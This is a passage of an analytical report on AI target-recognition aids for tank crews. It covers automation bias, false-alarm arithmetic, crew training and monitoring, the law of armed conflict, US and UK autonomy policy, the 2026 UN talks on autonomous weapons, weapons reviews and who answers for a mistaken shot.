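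Only twelve soldiers took part, and their trust in the cameras and displays varied widely, typically differing from the average by more than 30 points. The ratings also didn't cover software that recognises targets, so we can't infer from them how a gunner would respond to a box marking a target on the screen.

Trust may also spread within a crew. The robots' gunners thought poorly of the automatic driving even though they never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that they picked up this opinion from the soldiers who did. In a crew of two, one person's bad experience with the software could therefore put both off using it.

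The soldiers preferred to do tasks by hand even after a good deal of training on the automated systems, which supports the claim that crews will choose not to use an aid. But knowing when to stop trusting software that nearly always works is much harder than giving up on an obviously unreliable prototype.

### How often are crews wrong without help?

A fair assessment compares the software's mistakes with those that human gunners make. In the 1991 Gulf War, long before crews had this kind of software, friendly fire caused about a quarter of American combat deaths. Many of these victims were in armoured vehicles that other Americans had mistaken for Iraqi ones.

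Parrish and colleagues argue that identifying vehicles by eye has become harder. NATO and Warsaw Pact vehicles used to have distinctive outlines, but countries now buy vehicles from all over the world, and armies also use civilian vehicles in combat.

Their proposed remedy shows how hard a fair comparison is. They trained several image classifiers on about a thousand photographs, with Western vehicles labelled "friend" and Warsaw Pact designs labelled "foe". The best classifier was 91 per cent accurate in the final test. That test seems to have used only 32 pictures, because every score they report matches a whole number out of 32. The labels also don't account for the trade in vehicles that makes the problem hard, so a Ukrainian T-72 would count as a foe.

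This 91 per cent is not directly comparable with the 77 per cent that the cadets scored in practice, because the cadets were looking at aircraft and choosing by different rules. A proper test would show trained gunners the same thermal pictures with and without the software, and count both the friendly vehicles they shot and the enemies they let go. No public test of this kind seems to exist for tank crews.

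Judging whether a given number of mistakes with the software is bad requires knowing how many gunners make without it. Suppose a gunner without the software examines 200 harmless objects in a day and mistakes 3 per cent of them for enemies. That is six mistakes, so a gunner who made five with the software while examining the same number would be doing slightly better.

### What a 90 per cent rejection rate lets through

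In the earlier illustration, 20 of 1,000 objects were hostile, and the software gave 19 correct alerts and 49 false alarms. The outcome then depends heavily on the crew. If the crew accepts all the correct alerts and rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms, it still approves about 24 targets, of which about five are harmless.

A crew that rejects 99 per cent of the false alarms wrongly approves about one in every two sets of 49, so only about one in forty of its approved targets is harmless. A crew that rejects 90 per cent makes ten times as many of these mistakes.

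The cadets' results suggest that 90 per cent is a plausible guess. If a crew followed wrong alerts as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, it would accept about four of the 49 false alarms. At the civilians' rate, it would accept about nine. These figures are rough guides, because identifying an aircraft in a survey is a different task and the participants had already given their own answer.

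A second person could help a lot. If the gunner and commander each reject 90 per cent of false alarms and judge independently, together they reject 99 per cent. But two people looking at the same box around the same blurry shape will often make the same mistake, especially if the commander has already heard the gunner call it a tank.

The crew could also reach 99 per cent by rejecting every doubtful alert, but would then reject some of the 19 correct alerts. An army that measures only how many false alarms its crews reject would therefore reward them for ignoring the software.

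### Fatigue and long reliable use

The rate at which a crew rejects the software's suggestions will probably change over a campaign. To check a box the software has drawn around a possible target, a gunner has to search the picture for evidence against it, and a tired gunner may not make that effort. But *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people looking for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets, found that fatigue had a more complicated effect.

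When the participants were tired, they didn't use the software more, and their detection with it didn't get worse. Their trust in it fell, possibly because they had been using it for longer, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired gunner might therefore trust the software less and still be more confident when mistaking a barn for a tank. This would make it harder for a commander to tell from the gunner's voice which reports to question.

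Long use of a reliable aid can also lead crews to check it too little. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is plausible because a gunner who has checked 200 of the software's boxes and found a tank in each will see little reason to check the next one.

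Better software is still worth having unless the crew almost stops checking it. If an improved classifier cut false alarms from 49 to ten, the crew could reject only half of them and still make just five mistakes, the same as before. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, since a better classifier should have eliminated the easy ones. A crew that relies on the classifier may also stop searching for what it misses.

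### Training crews to disagree

One remedy is for instructors to insert deliberate errors during simulator training, such as putting a box around a barn or leaving a tank unmarked, and see what the crew does. The finding about varying accuracy suggests that this could keep people checking the software. It would also have addressed the gap in the Patriot crew's training.

A crew that rejects 90 per cent of false alarms has about a 35 per cent chance of catching all of ten planted ones, so a perfect score on ten is weak evidence of reliability. With 49 planted, that crew's chance of catching them all falls below 1 per cent, while a crew that rejects 99 per cent has about a 61 per cent chance. Instructors would therefore need to plant dozens of errors, and mix them with plenty of correct alerts so that the crew doesn't simply learn to reject everything. They should also keep planted errors out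 of vehicles with loaded guns.

The errors that instructors insert on purpose work best if they resemble the software's own. If the software confuses barns with tanks but instructors always put false boxes around cows, the crew will learn to reject boxes around cows and may still accept those around barns. Soldiers who find out that instructors have altered the display may also trust it less in battle, so instructors should explain each error afterwards.

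Practising without the software should help too, because people who can do a task themselves have some basis for disagreeing with the AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had identified none. This doesn't show that practice caused the difference, because some people were better than others from the start. Confidence can also make a gunner reject good advice.

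Manual practice also lets the crew carry on when the software fails. But it takes time that crews would otherwise spend learning the software's weaknesses, and a unit short of range time will be tempted to drop manual practice. A crew of two in a vehicle designed for software may also have no realistic way to practise everything by hand.

The third remedy is to monitor override rates, meaning how often crews reject the software's suggestions. This takes little effort because the vehicle can record the rates automatically, but they are easy to misread. In the illustration, a perfect crew would reject 49 of 68 alerts, or 72 per cent. Where half of the objects were hostile, the same software gave 475 correct alerts and 25 false ones, so a perfect crew would reject only 5 per cent. A low rate may therefore mean that the crew has stopped checking, or that it is in a tank battle, where many objects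 are hostile and most alerts are correct.

A sudden change in the rejection rate is more informative. If a crew's rate drops from 70 per cent to 20 over three nights in the same position, an officer should ask whether the enemy has arrived or the crew is tired. The unit would also have to review a sample of recordings to find out which rejections were right. The sample should include periods without alerts, when the software may have missed something. If crews expect punishment for a high or low rate, they will soon change their responses to produce the rate their officers want.

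The evidence for all three remedies is indirect. The cadet study suggests that military education reduces automation bias, but it doesn't identify which part of that education is responsible, and the cadets weren't practising any of the remedies. An army could get direct evidence fairly cheaply by giving some crews planted errors, others more manual practice and others their normal training, then testing all the crews a few months later when they are tired.

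## What do law and military rules require of the person who fires?

The law of armed conflict requires gunners to check what they are about to shoot at, however their army trains them. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain and Russia have joined it. The United States and Israel haven't, but they accept many of its rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state. The rules are older than today's target recognition software and make no exception for it, so a gunner looking at a box the software has drawn on a screen has the same duties as one looking through binoculars.

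### Three duties and a few seconds

Under the duty of distinction, soldiers may attack enemy fighters and military objectives, but not civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A tractor normally doesn't qualify, but one towing an enemy gun does, so correctly labelling a vehicle as a tractor may not settle whether soldiers can attack it. Soldiers may not attack enemy soldiers who are clearly surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, even if they are in a tank.

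The rule of distinction doesn't protect a friendly tank at the edge of the wood. Its crew aren't civilians, so a gunner who shoots it by mistake hasn't broken the rule. Armies try to prevent such mistakes through rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire. These can be stricter than the law, for example by requiring a crew to identify a vehicle as hostile before shooting.

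An attack on a lawful target must also be proportionate. Suppose an enemy tank is parked against a farmhouse with a family inside. The gunner must not fire if the expected harm to the family would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A tank about to fire on the platoon justifies more risk to the family than one waiting for repairs. A gunner rarely knows enough about the wider battle to judge this alone, so commanders often decide part of it beforehand, perhaps by forbidding explosive shells in a village.

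Soldiers must also take feasible precautions. They must do what they can to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be protected. The ATLAS prototype chose the ammunition automatically, but the gunner is still responsible for the choice. If farm workers are near a target vehicle that a single armour-piercing round would destroy, the gunner can't excuse firing a burst of explosive shells by saying it was the default.

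The treaty places much of this duty on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, which could be read to exclude a gunner who is following orders. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it said the duty to call off an attack applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. A gunner who hasn't yet pressed the switch has the practical possibility. If the gunner is there to make the final check, the army should make sure they also have the authority.

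### How much doubt is too much?

Under the Protocol, soldiers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. If it is unclear whether the enemy is using something that normally serves civilians, such as a house or school, they must presume that it is not. This second presumption applies more clearly to a barn than to an unidentified vehicle, but soldiers must verify the target in both cases.

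States interpret the rule on doubt differently. Britain said on ratification that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect their own troops. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to say that customary law contained no presumption of protection in cases of doubt. A 2023 revision tells commanders and other decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

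Neither government sets a percentage. Where few objects are hostile, most alerts can be false, so firing on an alert alone would be very hard to defend under either interpretation. In a tank battle, an alert is much better evidence. But the gunner has to know which situation applies and can't tell that from the confidence score.

How much more the gunner must check depends on what is feasible. If the shape hasn't moved and the crew's own vehicle is safe behind the ridge, the gunner can zoom in while the commander asks on the radio whether any friendly unit has entered the wood in the last four minutes. If a missile has just been fired from the wood, there may be no time for the radio call. An inquiry should judge either shot by what the crew knew or could reasonably have found out at the time.

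Decisions an army makes long before a fight also affect which checks are feasible during it. If the army buys a display that hides an object's surroundings, or removes the crew member who would have made the radio call, the gunner can make fewer checks in time. The gunner may then act lawfully in a situation that other people made unnecessarily dangerous, which is a good reason to put duties on designers and commanders too.

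### Judgements that software can't make

Software can help with distinction by showing the crew an object's likely type, its speed and whether its engine is warm. It could also help with proportionality by counting the people it detects close enough for a shell to harm. The crew would have to treat that count as a minimum, because a thermal sight can't detect people inside a house. They would have to keep looking for civilians themselves.

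Engineers have no agreed set of answers on which to train a network to weigh harm against military advantage, because two careful officers may disagree about whether destroying one tank justifies endangering a family of four. They could instead program a limit, such as a warning when the software detects more than three people near the target. But whoever chose the number three would have made part of the judgement months earlier, without seeing the farm. The warning could still give crews a reason to stop, as long as they never treat its absence as permission to fire.

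### What the Pentagon's Directive requires

The main US rules on autonomy in weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. They cover autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in armed platforms, including crewed ones, so they apply to tanks. Their central requirement is that designers allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

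The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. American diplomats have explained at the United Nations that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that it doesn't require manual control. For instance, a commander exercises some judgement by deciding when and where to switch on a defensive system. The 2012 version of the Directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, as the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits and mostly clarified the approval process, with a flowchart and a new working group.

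The Directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Directive has kept this definition since 2012. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify objects, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to engage. ATLAS, as the Army demonstrated it in 2020, fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

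The classification matters because an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous one doesn't, as long as it has no mode designed to work autonomously. This partly answers Stuart Russell's worry that the Army could easily remove the human approval step from ATLAS. The change might be technically easy, but adding an autonomous mode would bring the system under senior review, even if crews never used it. However, the Pentagon can waive the review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch urged it to limit those waivers and be more open about the reviews.

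A weapon's class depends on its design rather than on how crews behave, so a semi-autonomous weapon is still semi-autonomous if a tired gunner touches every picture and fires without looking. But that gunner may be breaking the rules even if the weapon complies with them, because people who authorise or operate autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

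Active protection systems are autonomous under this definition because no person selects the incoming rocket as a target. The Directive exempts them from senior review if people supervise them and they defend a crewed vehicle against attacks that leave little time to react. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning objects rather than people. A system could therefore intercept a rocket without senior review, but one that automatically turned the main gun on the soldier who fired the rocket would need senior approval.

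### The pending American revision

The Directive may soon change. In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by late November. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

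The Pentagon has already revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets. The text it approved in April 2026 envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another reprint of Bloomberg's reporting. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which is a stronger promise than the published Directive contains.

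The doctrine is mainly for staff who plan strikes. It describes a possible future and gives gunners no new orders, but applying the idea to ATLAS would change the gunner's job a great deal. If the software started the engagement and the gunner only monitored it, the gun could fire because the gunner had failed to object in time. Under the 2023 definitions, ATLAS would then be an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor.

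### British and Russian policy

British policy is similarly flexible. A 2022 Ministry of Defence statement requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so the phrase alone doesn't guarantee that a gunner will approve each shot.

The ministry's more detailed rules, JSP 936 (2024), cover AI throughout defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. They require teams to assess and manage risks throughout a system's life, and defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for this. The rules would therefore cover DigitalCrew's neural network even if it only drew boxes. The detector on Ajax is less clearly covered, because Thales built it without machine learning, but it still has to meet ordinary safety rules. Neither document sets out how carefully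 a gunner should examine a boxed shape before firing, so a gunner would need more specific instructions.

At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegation accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegation also saw no convincing case for new restrictions on weapons that use AI. An outsider can't use the statement to check what a T-90M gunner has to do before firing, whereas the American and British rules at least require testing and oversight.

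### Where the UN talks stand

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. They decide by consensus, so a few states can block a treaty that most want.

On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on "elements" for a possible future instrument. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the elements included a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on risk and accountability. Austria's delegate welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had insisted on fundamental last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

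At the final session, Türkiye said it did not interpret the references to control and human judgement as creating new legal standards or requiring constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. That interpretation would leave a state considerable freedom even if the elements became binding.

The review conference, held from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what to do with these elements. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but Russia obstructed the talks and the United States didn't support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Early on 21 November, the countries agreed to a compromise. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

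Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners had asked for more, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The new mandate goes beyond discussion because its purpose is to produce a text, but any state that opposes binding rules can still block them in 2028.

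The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. It regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Three days later, its president took the matter to the UN Security Council. According to the title of her speech, *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), no weapon or technology should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

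### Should the rules cover decision support?

None of this would necessarily affect a gunner's aid. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft by the expert group, described autonomous weapons as working "without intervention by a human operator". Delegations had also argued over whether to add the word "identify" to the description, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Adding it could matter for a weapon that fires by itself, but it wouldn't bring ATLAS within the description, because a soldier has to fire the gun.

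The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to keep the description broad so that the rules could deal with increasing autonomy. There is a good argument for also including decision support. A treaty that covers only the final step would let an army automate every earlier step and rely on a gunner who approves whatever the software suggests.

On the other hand, a treaty covering all software that helps a gunner could include ordinary trackers and perhaps rangefinders. Governments that rely on these would be less likely to join. Some aids, such as one that recognises a friendly tank, may also prevent mistakes, and a ban could keep them out of vehicles. The duties in attack already bind the gunner, so opponents can fairly ask what a new treaty would add.

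States could add legal duties for the people who design and buy the aid. They could require tests of whether crews catch the software's mistakes, and a record of each alert and what the crew did about it. Such rules would address automation bias without classing a gunsight as an autonomous weapon. They needn't be part of an autonomous weapons treaty, and states could probably introduce them sooner through national rules like JSP 936.

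The ICRC has similarly argued that decision support systems should support human judgement rather than replace it, and that the people who use them still have to make the decisions the law requires. It hasn't called for a ban on these systems. In its August 2026 working paper on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026), it supported draft requirements that the weapons' operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The same requirements would be sensible for a gunner's aid, and traceability would help investigators find out whether the software or the gunner had made a mistake.

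### Reviewing a weapon that changes with each update

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to check whether the law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare it develops or buys. The United States has its own policy of legal reviews. An ordinary shell stays much the same for years after its review, but a classifier can change within a week, as one did when soldiers and engineers trained it on wrecks at Fort Carson.

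An update can also improve software in some conditions and make it worse in others, as Liezenga and colleagues found with drone footage. Directive 3000.09 calls for further testing after changes, including checks that critical safety features still work. Testing the firing switch wouldn't reveal that the software had started misidentifying tractors as tanks, so testers also need to repeat the recognition tests.

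An army would need to test the software on about 300 varied tractor images, with no errors, to be reasonably confident that it labels fewer than 1 per cent of tractors as "tank". If the true rate were 1 per cent, the software would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests without a mistake. The army would need more images for night, snow and each other vehicle it cared about. It could reuse the images after an update only if the developers hadn't trained the software on them.

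American policy on counter-drone weapons shows the pressure to complete legal reviews quickly. In September 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered legal reviews of these weapons to finish within 10 days of reviewers receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services also can't repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The Pentagon issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

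Lawyers may be able to examine good test results in ten days, but engineers need longer to produce them. The rule on repeat reviews is reasonable for a new cable or a software fix that doesn't affect targeting, but retraining a classifier should count as a material change until tests show otherwise. Under the memo, systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, also don't need extensive legal review. If touching a box drawn by a camera aims a gun, reviewers should examine the camera and gun together, even though the camera alone might qualify for this exemption.

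### Who answers for a wrong shot?

Suppose the software labels a warm shape as a tank with 90 per cent confidence. The gunner looks at it through the sight for two seconds and fires. The shape is actually a farmer's tractor, and the shot kills the farmer.

A gunner who fires on civilians after honestly mistaking them for a military target probably hasn't committed a war crime. The International Criminal Court's statute covers intentional attacks on civilians, and an honest mistake can rule out that intent. Some courts have also treated recklessness as enough for certain war crimes, so a gunner who knew the software often mislabelled tractors and fired anyway would be at greater legal risk. Military law can punish lesser faults, such as carelessness or disobeying rules of engagement.

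A commander could be responsible for ordering the crew to use software in a village after learning that it didn't work there. The doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented or punished, is harder to apply. The software isn't a subordinate, and if the gunner made an honest mistake there may be no crime. An army could still discipline a commander for poor training or for ignoring reports of false alarms.

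Prosecutors would usually struggle to show that testers and engineers, who are further from the shot, intended the harm or knew it would happen. The army could at least dismiss or prosecute a tester for hiding bad results. Suing the manufacturer is difficult too. In the United States, a contractor can often avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't. This defence encourages contractors to disclose known weaknesses but gives them little reason to look for new ones.

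The state is the most obvious party to compensate the farmer's family. Under the Protocol, it is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The family doesn't have to prove that any individual committed a crime. But an attack that kills a civilian isn't always a violation, and if the crew took every feasible precaution, the state may owe nothing. It can still choose to pay, as the United States did in 1996, when it agreed to give $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the airliner the Vincennes shot down, without accepting legal liability.

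The gunner may therefore get most of the blame simply because everyone can see who pressed the switch. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for the failure of a system they only partly controlled. This doesn't excuse every gunner, since some will have ignored clear signs that the target was a farmer. An investigator needs to know which version of the software was running, what the gunner could see, how long they had, and what the army had told them about the software's mistakes. If the vehicle hasn't recorded the first three, the investigator may have to rely on the crew's memory of a brief and frightening event.
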